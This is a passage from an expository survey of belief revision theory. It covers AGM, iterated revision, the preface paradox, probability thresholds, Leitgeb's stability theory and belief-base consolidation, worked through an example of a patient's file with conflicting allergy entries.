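The report is true in three worlds. The nearest two are at distance 1, so the doctor concludes that the patient takes exactly one of the drugs. Taking neither would require a second change, which the report does not justify.

The operator also does well on the consistent version of the patient's file, which has only entries 1, 3 and 4. When the allergy test comes back negative, the nearest world differs only in the value of a, so the operator keeps the beliefs about asthma, age and the vaccine.

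Counting letters can also give a poor answer. Suppose the doctor learns instead that the patient is not due for a vaccine. The nearest world changes e alone, so the patient is still over 65 and the rule "if over 65, due for a vaccine" is false. Gärdenfors's advice to protect general laws would favour keeping the rule and doubting the recorded age. Dalal's operator can't give the rule this protection because it counts only changed letters, and the rule isn't a letter. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999) studied the whole family of operators based on a distance between worlds, and a different distance could count some changes as larger than others.

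### What happens when the beliefs are already inconsistent

The patient's full file also contains entry 2. AGM works with belief sets, so it must first close the file under consequence. The result is the only inconsistent belief set, the whole language L, which no longer shows which entries were in conflict.

*Belief Revision and Rational Inference*, by Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann, nevertheless allows revision to start from L, the inconsistent theory. Suppose a receptionist enters the patient's new phone number, f, which is unrelated to allergies, asthma or vaccines. The postulates apply as follows.

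- Inclusion requires the result to be part of L+f. That is L itself, so Inclusion rules out nothing.
- Vacuity applies only if ¬f is not in K. But L contains every sentence, including ¬f, so Vacuity never applies.
- Success requires the result to contain f, and Consistency requires it to be consistent.

The basic postulates thus allow any consistent belief set that contains f. One such set is Cn({f}), and always keeping only the input when revising L also satisfies the supplementary postulates. When the clinic records a phone number, it can therefore lose the patient's asthma, age and vaccine, along with the dispute about penicillin, without violating any postulate.

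AGM doesn't require this result. It also allows Cn({c, d, e, f}), which a sensible doctor would want, and a belief set in which the patient is nine years old and has diabetes. The remainders show why AGM provides no basis for choosing among these. They are the largest parts of L that don't imply ¬f, and each corresponds to a world where f is true. With the letters a, c, d, e and f, there are sixteen such worlds. The belief set gives no reason to prefer any of them, since the four entries that might have provided one were lost when the file became L.

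Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, call this escape from inconsistency a defect in the AGM postulates. They argue that someone with an inconsistent belief set regards every world as completely implausible, yet must also rank some f-worlds as more plausible than others to reach consistent beliefs on learning f. No ranking can represent the inconsistent belief set L in the usual way, because every ranking of finitely many worlds has some lowest ones, and whatever is true in those is consistent. The representation theorem therefore has to exclude L or treat it as a special case.

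In Friedman and Halpern's own model, a reasoner updates plausibilities much as one conditions probabilities on evidence. A reasoner who becomes inconsistent stays inconsistent, whatever they learn next. This avoids the mysterious recovery, but is no more useful to a clinic deciding whether to book a vaccine.

Freund and Lehmann instead extended the treatment of L to every conflict. They studied an additional postulate under which revising K by any input that contradicts it gives the same result as revising L by that input. A doctor who follows it starts from scratch whenever a finding contradicts what they believed, even if their earlier beliefs were consistent. Freund and Lehmann admitted that this was severe.

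A defender of AGM can answer that its reasoners never need to escape L, because Consistency keeps them out of it if they begin with consistent beliefs and revise only by consistent inputs. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defines AGM revision only for consistent theories, and Booth and Varzinczak also assume a consistent starting point. The reply is a good one for a reasoner who learned everything through AGM revision, but somebody put together the patient's file from different clinics' entries, and no earlier AGM reasoner had checked the combination.

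Booth and Varzinczak also argue that one could drop the demand for a consistent result. They imagine someone who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. The news makes this person's beliefs inconsistent until they hear that the king visited a local school that day. On this view, inconsistency can be a temporary sign that someone needs to ask for an explanation.

### Levi on commitment

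Another complaint is that no doctor with a contradictory file really believes that the patient is nine years old. Levi's reading of a belief set as a person's commitments answers this complaint. The person's actual beliefs are their performance, which usually falls short of those commitments. By the standards of classical logic, a doctor who accepts all four entries is committed to everything. The doctor's failure to draw the absurd conclusions shows only that their performance falls short of their commitments.

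This is a good answer to the objection that belief sets are bad psychology. It also explains Consistency, since commitments that include every sentence can't guide anyone and need repair. But it doesn't help with the repair, because the doctor's commitments are the same whether the contradiction in the file is about an allergy or a blood group. It also assumes that people are committed to exactly the classical consequences of what they accept. In Belnap's or Priest's logic, accepting both a and ¬a doesn't commit the doctor to any view on whether the patient is nine.

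### Revising more than once

An AGM revision starts with a belief set and a ranking but returns only a belief set. The next revision needs a ranking too, and the original postulates place almost no limits on what it may be.

Friedman and Halpern show that the belief set alone doesn't determine how a person should revise it. In their example, adapted to the two drugs, a doctor believes that the patient takes both but is surer of drug Y. If the pharmacist reports that the patient takes at most one of them, the doctor should keep believing that the patient takes Y. But if a second pharmacy had first confirmed drug X, making the doctor surer of X than of Y, the doctor should respond to the same report by keeping X. Yet by Vacuity, confirming an existing belief leaves the belief set unchanged. If revision depends only on the belief set and the input, the doctor has to respond identically in both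 cases.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that AGM fails to protect conditional beliefs, meaning beliefs about what one would conclude on learning something else. They added four postulates to AGM.

- DP1: if q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. If the later information already includes the earlier, the earlier makes no difference.
- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. If the later information contradicts the earlier, the reasoner ends up as if they had never received the earlier.
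- DP3: if K∗q implies p, then so does (K∗p)∗q. If learning q alone would lead to p, learning p beforehand doesn't prevent it.
- DP4: if K∗q doesn't imply ¬p, then neither does (K∗p)∗q. If learning q alone wouldn't rule out p, learning p beforehand can't make q rule it out.

Darwiche and Pearl proved these equivalent to four conditions on rankings, listed in the online notes *Darwiche & Pearl (1997)*. Revising by p must preserve the order among the worlds where p is true and the order among those where it is false. It may make p-worlds more plausible relative to the others, but never less. So a doctor who thinks a rash would probably mean an infection can't lose that opinion for no reason while learning something else.

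When Darwiche and Pearl first proposed the postulates in 1994, they stated them for belief sets, and Freund and Lehmann showed that in this form DP2 contradicts AGM. Suppose Doctor Green has no opinion about the drugs, while Doctor Brown believes that the patient takes X or Y. When both learn that the patient takes X, their belief sets become identical, since X implies "X or Y". Then both learn that the patient doesn't take X. According to DP2, Brown should conclude that the patient takes Y, and Green should not. But an operation defined only on belief sets must give both doctors the same result. The 1997 version avoids the problem by revising epistemic states, which include a belief set and further information such as a ranking.

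Dalal's operator gets Brown's case wrong because it measures distance afresh from the current beliefs, which don't record why Brown had believed "X or Y". Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, proved that a class of intuitive operators, including Dalal's, violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

The postulates also fail to protect some beliefs that one might hope to keep. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, repeated by Friedman and Halpern, an observer sees a strange animal that looks like a bird and, on closer inspection, is red. An expert then says that it is a mammal. Craig Boutilier's operator moves only the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the bottom of the ranking, and the observer stops believing that the animal is red. The operator satisfies all four postulates because none of them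 requires the observer to keep that belief here.

DP2 can even force such a loss. Suppose a doctor with no previous opinions reads entry 1, "allergic to penicillin and asthmatic", and then gets a negative allergy test. The test result contradicts the entry as a whole, so the doctor must end up with the same beliefs as if they had never read it, and no longer believes that the patient is asthmatic.

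With the actual file, the doctor keeps the belief about asthma because entry 2 repeats it. Reading the four entries in order, the doctor accepts entry 1, replaces it with entry 2, and then adds the age and the vaccination rule. The result is Cn({¬a, c, d, e}), which is consistent and keeps everything undisputed. But if entry 2 had come first, the doctor would have concluded that the patient is allergic. The conclusion therefore depends on the order in which the two clinics' notes reached the file, which is poor evidence about whether the patient is allergic to penicillin.

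Once someone has combined the entries and closed them under consequence, the Darwiche–Pearl postulates can't recover what was lost, because they preserve parts of an existing ranking and no ranking matches L. They also allow the clinic to forget everything when it records the phone number. Suppose the doctor responds to the first sentence that arrives, in this case f, by ranking all the worlds where it is true equally at the bottom and all the others equally above them, and then makes later revisions in any way the postulates allow. This policy satisfies all four postulates, but after the receptionist's update the doctor believes only Cn({f}).

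## Can it be rational to keep inconsistent beliefs? The argument since Makinson's preface paradox

Under AGM, a reasoner who learns something consistent must end up with consistent beliefs. Twenty years before he helped develop the theory, David Makinson described a sensible person who seems to break this rule.

### An author who expects mistakes

Makinson (1965) observes in *The Paradox of the Preface* that academic authors often thank their colleagues and take the blame for any remaining errors. Some go further and say that there are errors. Such an author believes each statement in the book. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, which is a good reason to think that this one contains some too. The statements in the book and the statement that at least one of them is false can't all be true. The author can see this, yet still seems reasonable in believing them all.

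Suppose the book makes 500 independent claims, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66 per cent. The preface's statement that the book contains at least one error is therefore about 99.3 per cent likely to be true, slightly more than any single claim. If the threshold for belief is 99 per cent confidence, the author should believe all 500 claims and the preface's statement.

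Two entries conflict in the patient's file, but any 500 of the 501 sentences here are consistent, so no smaller group is to blame, and the methods described so far do badly. Suppose the author believes the 500 claims and then revises by the preface with Dalal's operator, treating each claim as one letter. In each of the nearest worlds where the preface is true, exactly one claim is false. The author therefore concludes that the book contains exactly one error, which has a probability of 3.3 per cent, and no longer believes any individual claim. Skeptical consequence, applied to all 501 sentences, gives "at most one error", which has a probability of 4 per cent. Both methods assume that as little as possible has gone wrong, but we should expect about five errors in this book.

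The paradox needs four premises, and each has its opponents.

| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| The author may rationally believe each claim in the book. | Hannes Leitgeb, for whom the author believes only that the great majority are true |
| The author may rationally believe the preface. | Isaac Levi, for whom fully believing something leaves no serious possibility that it is false |
| Anyone who may rationally believe several things may also believe them joined with "and". | Henry Kyburg and Richard Foley, who allow belief in whatever is probable enough |
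| Nobody may rationally believe a contradiction. | Graham Priest, who allows exceptions and treats consistency as one virtue to weigh among others |

Makinson's answer in 1965 was tentative. He accepted that each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the one stated in the preface, but denied that the whole set is rational. He admitted that this had a "perhaps unwelcome" implication, since the author must then change some beliefs to have a rational set, and he didn't say which ones.

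Makinson later became more willing to leave inconsistent beliefs alone. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepts that holding them can be rational and sets out criteria for when it is reasonable. He also partly restores the rule of joining beliefs with "and", treating it as "lossy" because a conjunction can be less probable than its parts. The loss is limited, since the chance that a conjunction is false is at most the sum of the chances that its parts are false. If each claim is 99 per cent probable, a conjunction of two is at least 98 per cent probable, and a conjunction of ten at least 90 per cent. Short arguments from well-supported beliefs therefore stay fairly safe.

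*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a dissertation from the University of Rochester, defends the stricter position that one can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not a set that one knows to be inconsistent. On this view, Gottlob Frege could have been rational in believing the inconsistent axioms he worked with for years before Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the problem in 1902. The author in Makinson's paradox isn't rational, because he knows from the start that his beliefs are inconsistent.

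### Harman on logic and reasoning

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman challenged the idea that logic determines what people should believe. Logic is about which sentences follow from which, while reasoning is a process in which people change their minds. Someone who believes p and "if p then q" doesn't always have to conclude q, because if q is absurd, it may be better to give up p. Similarly, people can use logic to show that certain beliefs can't all be true, but not to decide which one to drop or whether dropping one is worth the time.

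That matters for people with limited time and memory, who can't check all their beliefs for consistency and may have no idea how to repair a contradiction when they find one. Harman's example was the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is not true." It shows that most people's ordinary beliefs about truth are inconsistent, and philosophers have not agreed on how to repair them. Harman thought the sensible response for most people was to admit the inconsistency, regard it as undesirable, and try not to exploit it.

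This is a strong argument against a duty to repair every contradiction as soon as it is found. It is weaker against AGM, whose defenders can reply that the theory describes what a reasoner is committed to, in Levi's sense, and that repairs may take time. But the reasoner still needs to know what to do until the repair is made. "Don't exploit the contradiction" is good advice for the doctor, who can follow it easily when the patient's file has only four entries. With hundreds of entries, the doctor would need a rule for telling which proofs exploit a contradiction.

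### Beliefs in fragments

David Lewis gave a simpler example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He did not go on to believe everything, as explosion would allow. Lewis thought this was because his beliefs had been in fragments. Each fragment was consistent, and he relied on different fragments in different situations, never on all of them at once. When he put them together, he changed his mind about the directions.

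Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He understood beliefs as dispositions to act, and a person can have one set of dispositions at work and another at home. Each of these sets is a fragment, and within it the person believes whatever follows from it. But if one fragment contains p and another contains q, the person believes p and believes q without believing p∧q. Jaśkowski's logic of discussion has the same structure, with participants in a discussion in place of fragments of one person's beliefs.

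Fragmentation explains Lewis's inconsistent beliefs about the street better than it explains those of the writer in Makinson's example. Lewis had not noticed the conflict, and noticing it was enough to remove it. Makinson's writer has all 501 sentences in view and sees no urgent need to change any of them.

The main objection to the view is that it doesn't explain which fragment is active. Suppose one fragment of a doctor's beliefs includes the belief that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and another includes the belief that the patient isn't. If the doctor prescribes penicillin, we can say the second fragment was active, and if the doctor doesn't, we can say the first was. Since the view fits either choice, it doesn't predict which one the doctor will make.

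Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have tried to answer this objection by linking information to tasks. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet answer at once when asked whether "dreamt" does. Elga and Rayo describe this person with a table that lists the information available in response to each kind of prompt. The table can be used to make predictions, since the same prompt should produce the same information next time. But it doesn't settle when a person ought to bring the information together, and that question is more urgent than prediction for a doctor about to prescribe penicillin.

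### Bohr's atom

Scientists sometimes seem to knowingly use inconsistent assumptions. According to classical electrodynamics, an accelerating electric charge gives off light and loses energy. An electron circling a nucleus is always accelerating, so it should spiral inwards and the atom should collapse. In 1913 Niels Bohr assumed that in certain orbits the electron gives off no light. Yet physicists went on using classical electrodynamics to study the light that atoms give off.

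In *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. part I*, Brown and Priest (2004) proposed a way to reason with such assumptions.

1. Divide the premises into chunks, each of them consistent.
2. Specify which sentences may pass from each chunk to each other chunk, and choose one chunk to supply the final answer.
3. Work out the consequences of each chunk separately. Classical logic will do.
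4. Copy the permitted consequences into the chunks that may receive them, where they become extra premises.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for as long as anything new passes. The conclusions are whatever the output chunk then implies.

Brown and Priest first applied this to the early calculus. To find the slope of x², mathematicians compared its values at x and x+dx, where dx is infinitely small. In one chunk, dx is not zero, so they can divide by it to get a slope of ((x+dx)²−x²)/dx = 2x+dx. That result passes into the output chunk without the assumption that dx is not zero. In the output chunk dx is zero, so the slope becomes 2x.

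The result depends on which sentences step 2 lets pass. Brown and Priest (2015) show in *Chunk and permeate II* that if a sentence may pass whenever it is consistent with the chunk that receives it, unrelated conclusions follow. Suppose the patient's two allergy entries are in different chunks. The chunk with ¬a implies "if the patient is allergic, the patient has diabetes", because an "if" sentence with a false first half is true in classical logic. This sentence is consistent with the chunk that contains a, so it passes, and that chunk now implies that the patient has diabetes. The same reasoning also yields "no diabetes". If only sentences about asthma may pass, and the output chunk holds the patient's age and the vaccination rule, the doctor can conclude that the patient has asthma, is a certain age and should get the vaccine, but can conclude nothing about penicillin. This restriction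 requires someone to know in advance that sentences about asthma are safe to pass.

For hydrogen, the quantum chunk contains Bohr's assumptions about the electron, with mass m, charge e, speed v and an orbit of radius r.

- Electrical attraction keeps the electron in a circle, so e²/r² = mv²/r.
- Only some orbits are possible, those where mvr = nħ for a whole number n. Here ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π.
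- These two equations fix the energy of each orbit, Eₙ = −me⁴/(2ħ²n²).
- An electron that drops from orbit i to orbit f gives off light of frequency (Eᵢ−E_f)/h.

It follows that the frequency is R(1/n_f² − 1/nᵢ²), where R = me⁴/(4πħ³). Using the measurements available in 1913, Bohr calculated R as 3.1×10¹⁵ per second, and the value found from the light of hydrogen was 3.29×10¹⁵. With the value from hydrogen's light, a drop from the third orbit to the second gives a wavelength of 656 nanometres, which is red.

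So far the derivation hasn't used the classical theory of light. But to compare the result with an experiment, a physicist had to know how light of that frequency behaves in a spectroscope, and at the time only classical electrodynamics could explain that. The frequencies therefore pass into a classical chunk. The law that accelerating charges give off light doesn't pass the other way, so the derivation never leads to the conclusion that the atom collapses.

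Historians and philosophers of science have objected that nobody believed the inconsistent combination. Vickers, in *Theory Flexibility and Inconsistency in Science*, argues that physicists noticed the conflict immediately, and that those who took the quantum assumptions seriously came to regard classical electrodynamics as an approximation to a future theory. Some deny that Bohr's theory was inconsistent to begin with. Vickers (2008), in *Bohr's Theory of the Atom*, concludes that it became inconsistent only in 1917, when physicists added a further quantum principle. Vickers later came to think that this dispute is mostly about what counts as part of "Bohr's theory", and that it is more useful to ask what physicists believed and how they reasoned.

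Vickers partly agrees with Brown and Priest about how the physicists reasoned. They made inferences as if the assumptions were exactly true, then treated the results with suspicion. They didn't read every equals sign in the classical equations as "approximately equals", which would have removed the inconsistency. They were in no danger of explosion, since anyone who derives a contradiction knows that something has gone wrong and backtracks.

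Brown and Priest don't claim the physicists had inconsistent beliefs. They note that some, including Bohr, hoped the quantum restrictions applied only to the interaction of light with matter, and that others expected a new electrodynamics. *Chunk and permeate III* (Benham, Mortensen and Priest 2014) applies the method to a function that the physicist Paul Dirac used in an apparently inconsistent way. In a note to that paper, the mathematician and philosopher Chris Mortensen goes further than Brown and Priest. He thinks that someone who stops some consequences from passing doesn't fully accept the premises, and so can't fully accept the conclusion either. On his view, the method helps people discover results that still need a proper proof, and finding one for Dirac's function took thirty years.

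The case of Bohr's atom is therefore good evidence that one can reason well from inconsistent assumptions, but it does little to show that one can rationally believe them, so it doesn't refute AGM's requirement that beliefs be consistent. Still, physicists in 1913 needed to know what they could infer from their working assumptions, and they could not have used AGM to work this out without first making those assumptions consistent.

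### The case for consistency

The simplest defence of consistency is that inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. Someone who holds inconsistent beliefs but aims to believe only truths has failed, and can know this without checking any of those beliefs against evidence.

Foley replied that avoiding certain error is too much to ask. According to Shear and Fitelson's *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (2018), he argued that a rule against recognizable inconsistency would push us towards believing only what is certain or nearly so. The numbers for the book support him. An author who deletes the preface is no longer certain to have made an error, but the chance of one is still 99.3 per cent. It seems odd that the remaining 0.7 per cent should decide whether the author is rational.

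Mark Kaplan offered a better defence of consistency in *Decision Theory as Philosophy* (1996). People such as prosecutors and referees criticize others' views by deriving contradictions from them. If inconsistent beliefs can be rational, the target of such an argument can admit that the beliefs can't all be true and still keep all of them.

Someone who ties belief to probability has a good answer, at least for short arguments. If n sentences can't all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 1. If each has at most a 1 per cent chance of being false, there must be at least 100 sentences. More generally, if the threshold for belief is a probability of t, an inconsistent set of beliefs has at least 1/(1−t) members. Kaplan's critic can therefore still refute anyone with a threshold of 99 per cent by deriving a contradiction from fewer than 100 of their beliefs.

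The preface paradox therefore doesn't support believing both allergy entries in the patient's file. The entries directly contradict each other, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and can't both be above one half. A doctor may have excellent reasons other than probability to keep both in the file. But the doctor's situation differs enough from that of Makinson's author that an argument for tolerating the inconsistency in one doesn't carry over to the other.

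Consistency by itself is easy to restore, since the author can drop a single claim, say number 17. But AGM also requires closure, which means the author must believe whatever follows from their beliefs. The preface and the other 499 claims imply that number 17 is false, so the author would have to believe this, which is absurd because its probability is 1 per cent.

### Revising by a probability threshold

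Shear and Fitelson worked out which of AGM's postulates hold if belief is just high probability. Their reasoner believes a sentence whenever its probability is at least t, where t is above one half. This rule is the Lockean thesis, which Foley named after John Locke. On learning E, the reasoner replaces the probability of each sentence X with its conditional probability given E, P(X|E), and then applies the threshold again.

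| AGM postulate | Under threshold revision |
|---|---|
| Success | always holds, because the input gets probability 1 |
| Inclusion | always holds |
| Extensionality | always holds, because equivalent sentences are equally probable |
| Closure | can fail at any threshold below 1 |
| Consistency | can fail at any threshold below 1 |
| Vacuity | can fail at any threshold below 1, but only above about 0.618 if the old beliefs are consistent and closed |

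Perhaps surprisingly, Inclusion holds, so probabilities never support new conclusions that don't follow logically from the old beliefs and the input. This is because "if E then X" is always at least as probable as X given E. So if the reasoner believes X after learning E, they already believed "if E then X", and could have deduced X from that and E.

Closure and Consistency fail in both the preface case and Kyburg's lottery paradox from 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 per cent chance of losing. A reasoner who believes whatever is at least 99 per cent likely therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win.

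Shear and Fitelson were more interested in Vacuity. Part of it, which they call Preservation, requires a reasoner to keep all old beliefs if the input is consistent with them. Suppose an object is drawn at random from an urn that holds four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. A reasoner with a threshold of 0.85 has only one substantial belief, that the object is either not red or a circle, which is true of nine of the ten objects. The reasoner then learns that the object is red. This doesn't contradict the belief, so an AGM reasoner keeps it and concludes that the object is a circle. But only two of the three red objects are circles, a proportion below the threshold, so the threshold reasoner drops the belief and has no opinion about the shape.

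The beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after, so this disagreement does not arise from the preface or the lottery. If belief requires a threshold probability, evidence that merely makes a belief less likely can be enough to remove it. The threshold reasoner seems right about the urn, where the AGM reasoner starts with a much higher standard but ends up believing something with a probability of two thirds.

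The figure 0.618 is the inverse of the golden ratio. For the proof, suppose the old beliefs are consistent and closed, E is consistent with them, and learning E removes the belief X.

1. The reasoner didn't believe E beforehand. Otherwise closure would have given them "E and X" as well, and X would have survived. So P(E) is below t.
2. Afterwards P(X|E) is below t, so the probability of "E and X", which is P(E) times P(X|E), is below t².
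3. The reasoner didn't believe "not both E and X", since that and X would have implied that E is false. So the probability of "E and X" is above 1−t.
4. Therefore 1−t is less than t², which is possible only if t is above (√5−1)/2, about 0.618.

Shear and Fitelson conclude that, at or below that threshold, the two methods agree as long as the beliefs are consistent and closed both before and after the update. A doctor with a threshold of 0.6 might be 70 per cent sure of one diagnosis and give 10 per cent to each of three others. These beliefs are consistent and closed. If a test rules out the first diagnosis, each of the others has a probability of one third. The doctor then believes each one is wrong, although one of them must be right.

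The methods also agree at a threshold of 1, but this is because the hard cases of revision, where new information contradicts existing beliefs, never come up. A reasoner who believes only what is certain gives such information probability zero, and ordinary conditional probability isn't defined for it.

High thresholds cause a problem for Makinson's author. Suppose a reader proves that the book contains at least one error, without finding out where. The author already believed this, but the probability of each claim now falls from 99 per cent to about 98.99, just under the threshold, so the author has to give up all 500 claims. In AGM, Vacuity rules this out. A threshold of 98 per cent would avoid the problem here, but any sharp threshold will cause it in some cases.

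At thresholds of 0.618 or lower, the reasoner may even go from believing a claim to believing its negation. If E and X each have a probability of 0.6, and the probability that both are true is 0.2, a reasoner with a threshold of 0.6 believes E and believes X. After learning E, which they already believed, they believe that X is false. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) offers an account between the two methods, on which learning something one already believes never makes one lose a belief, but learning something merely consistent with one's beliefs can.

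To set the threshold for belief, Shear and Fitelson use a result by Kevin Dorst, who gives a reasoner r points for each true belief and takes away w points for each false one. The expected score is highest if the reasoner believes whatever has a probability of at least w/(r+w). With 1 point for a truth and a penalty of 49 for a falsehood, the threshold is 0.98. Believing a claim in the book then has an expected score of half a point, and believing the preface about two thirds of a point, so dropping any of the 501 beliefs would lower the author's expected score.

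A threshold of 0.618 corresponds to a penalty for a false belief that is only 1.62 times the reward for a true one. Shear and Fitelson therefore regard AGM as a policy for people who are willing to risk error. Their argument depends on scoring each belief separately. Kaplan could object that this leaves out most of what beliefs are for, since a scientist or a lawyer has to combine them in arguments.

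The two approaches are not rivals on every point. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) compares several ways of reasoning from a supposition and defends the old idea that updating by conditional probability is the probabilistic version of revision.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* lists two serious drawbacks of the threshold view: a person can believe two claims without believing their conjunction, and a person's beliefs can be inconsistent. Leitgeb's stability theory avoids both and still ties belief to probability. Under this theory, a person should believe X if its probability is above some number r, which is at least one half, and would stay above r after the person learned anything they don't already believe to be false.

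Leitgeb proved that a person meets this condition for some r exactly when their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, their beliefs are consistent and closed, and some confidence threshold t separates what they believe from what they don't. Which thresholds work depends on the person's probabilities, so t isn't fixed in advance. Leitgeb also showed how to revise such beliefs while satisfying all the AGM postulates.

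In the urn, "it isn't red, or it's a circle" is stable for r = 0.65. Of the evidence consistent with it, learning that the object is red lowers its probability most, and only to two thirds. Leitgeb's reasoner therefore keeps the belief on learning this and concludes that the object is a circle, as in AGM. Shear and Fitelson point out that their reasoner's new beliefs are stable too, and meet all of Leitgeb's conditions for revision except the one that includes Preservation. Choosing among stable beliefs therefore requires a further criterion.

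The theory works less well for the book. When r is one half, a belief that isn't certain is stable only if each possibility it allows is more probable than all the possibilities it excludes put together. The belief that the book has at most one error fails this condition. It allows the possibility that only claim 17 is wrong, which has a probability of less than 0.01 per cent, and excludes all the possibilities with two or more errors, which together have a probability of 96 per cent. Raising the permitted number of errors doesn't help until almost nothing is excluded. If we distinguish every combination of true and false claims, the strongest stable belief short of certainty is only that at least one of the 500 claims is true.

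Leitgeb makes the possibilities depend on what is under discussion. If the topic is how reliable the book is as a whole, the author can believe that at least 485 of the claims are true, which has a probability of over 99.9 per cent. In *A Way Out of the Preface Paradox?* (2014), Leitgeb suggested that publishing a book really expresses this sort of belief. If someone asks only whether claim 17 is true, the author can believe that as well. The author's beliefs are consistent within each conversation, but the author can't join the answers from 500 conversations with "and". This is very close to Lewis's fragments, except that the question someone asks determines which fragment is active.

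## Belief bases and local repair, 1989 to 2003

AGM handles the patient's full file badly because it closes the four entries under logical consequence and then no longer distinguishes them from what follows from them. From 1989 onwards, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and several others developed ways to change the entries themselves. In this approach, a belief that merely follows from the entries is held only as long as they support it.

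This removes two oddities of AGM. Suppose a doctor's base has one entry for drug X and one for drug Y, and the doctor must stop believing that the patient takes both. The doctor can keep either entry, but the strange remainder "both or neither" no longer arises, because it was never an entry in the base. Recovery also fails, as it should. In the Cleopatra example, the reader drops both the son and the daughter from the base, and learning that Cleopatra did have a child restores neither belief.

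Belief bases also distinguish between different contradictions, as in the example of the files with the penicillin dispute and the two blood groups. Parsia, whose 2009 dissertation compares several methods of confining contradictions, adds that belief sets lose a distinction that revision preserves. A doctor who believes that a patient has an allergy and a certain blood group would revise those beliefs very differently depending on which one was denied, but simply adding either denial to the belief set produces the same set.

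### Kernels and incisions

To remove a belief from a base, we first find the entries that support it. A kernel for a sentence is a set of entries that implies the sentence when no smaller part of the set does. If the file has only entries 1, 3 and 4, the vaccine sentence (e) has one kernel, {3, 4}. To stop believing e, the doctor has to delete the age or the rule.

A sentence may have several kernels, and the doctor must delete at least one entry from each. An incision function chooses these entries and picks nothing from outside the kernels. Kernel contraction, which Hansson introduced in 1994, deletes the chosen entries. Wassermann (2010) reports in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics* that Hansson proved a representation theorem for kernel contraction and showed that it is more general than choosing among the remainders of a base.

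The extra generality can allow needless deletions. Suppose a third clinic adds a note to the full file containing only "not allergic to penicillin". There are now two minimal conflicts, one between entries 1 and 2 and one between entry 1 and the new note. An incision function may select both entry 1 and the new note for deletion, even though deleting entry 1 alone would resolve both conflicts. Choosing among remainders never produces this result, because it either keeps entry 1, keeps both entry 2 and the note, or deletes all three.

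Kernel contraction resembles Raymond Reiter's earlier method for finding faults in machines (1987), and Wassermann (2000) compares the two in *Local Diagnosis*. Reiter starts by assuming every component works, collects the minimal sets of these assumptions that conflict with an observation, and looks for a set of components that includes at least one from each conflict. He accepts only minimal sets of components, so he would not delete the third clinic's note along with entry 1.

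### Consolidating the patient's file

Consolidation makes an inconsistent base consistent. The usual method is to contract the base by a contradiction, which means removing at least one entry from every minimal inconsistent set. The patient's file has only one such set, {1, 2}, so consolidation can remove entry 1, entry 2, or both.

| Entries deleted | Entries left | Penicillin allergy | Asthma | Vaccine due |
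|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 4 | no opinion | no opinion | yes |

The age and the vaccination rule always survive because they are not part of any conflict. This improves on AGM, which allowed the clinic to lose them. But nothing in the file justifies deleting one allergy entry rather than the other, and deleting both leaves {d, d→e}, which no longer implies that the patient has asthma, although both clinics reported it.

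Delgrande, in *Revising by an Inconsistent Set of Formulas*, argues that a reasoner who receives reports of this form should accept the part they share. The reasoner revises by all the reports at once, by finding their maximal consistent subsets, considering the worlds where at least one of these subsets is true, and believing whatever holds in the most plausible of those worlds. The patient has asthma in all of them. If allergy and no allergy are equally plausible, the doctor suspends judgement about penicillin but still believes the patient has asthma. Delgrande also points out that if the facts aren't changing, there is no general reason to prefer the latest report. Unlike the Darwiche–Pearl doctor's beliefs, the result therefore doesn't depend on which clinic's note came in first. But the resulting belief set is consistent and no longer records that the clinics disagreed.

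A clinic could also keep the asthma on record by writing the two halves of an allergy entry separately. The base would then be {a, ¬a, c, d, d→e}, and removing a and ¬a, its only conflict, would leave c in place. Tom Costello raised this sort of sensitivity to wording at a 1998 workshop where Hansson and Wassermann presented a preliminary version of their work. Their logic treated a conjunction differently from its two halves, and Costello asked, "Isn't this very strange?" Wassermann replied that it depended on how one retrieves the relevant beliefs. Bob Kowalski suggested converting sentences to a standard form first, but Wassermann doubted that people store their beliefs that way.

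However, splitting the entries beforehand would hide that the two halves came from the same source, which matters if a clinic mixed up two patients.

Consolidation also needs a way to decide which entry to cut. Ribeiro and Thimm (2021), in *Consolidation via Tacit Culpability Measures*, base the choice on measures of how much each formula contributes to the inconsistency. In the original file, entries 1 and 2 contribute equally, so this gives no reason to cut one rather than the other. With the third clinic's note added, entry 1 is involved in two conflicts and each entry it conflicts with is involved in only one, so a simple count would pick entry 1 for removal. The count would be misleading if the third clinic had just copied the second clinic's notes.

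### Adding first and repairing afterwards

On a base, revision by AGM's Levi identity is called internal revision, and a reasoner can also take its two steps in the opposite order:

- internal revision by p: remove ¬p, then add p;
- external revision by p: add p, then remove ¬p.

External revision may pass through an inconsistent base on the way, so it works on bases but not on belief sets.

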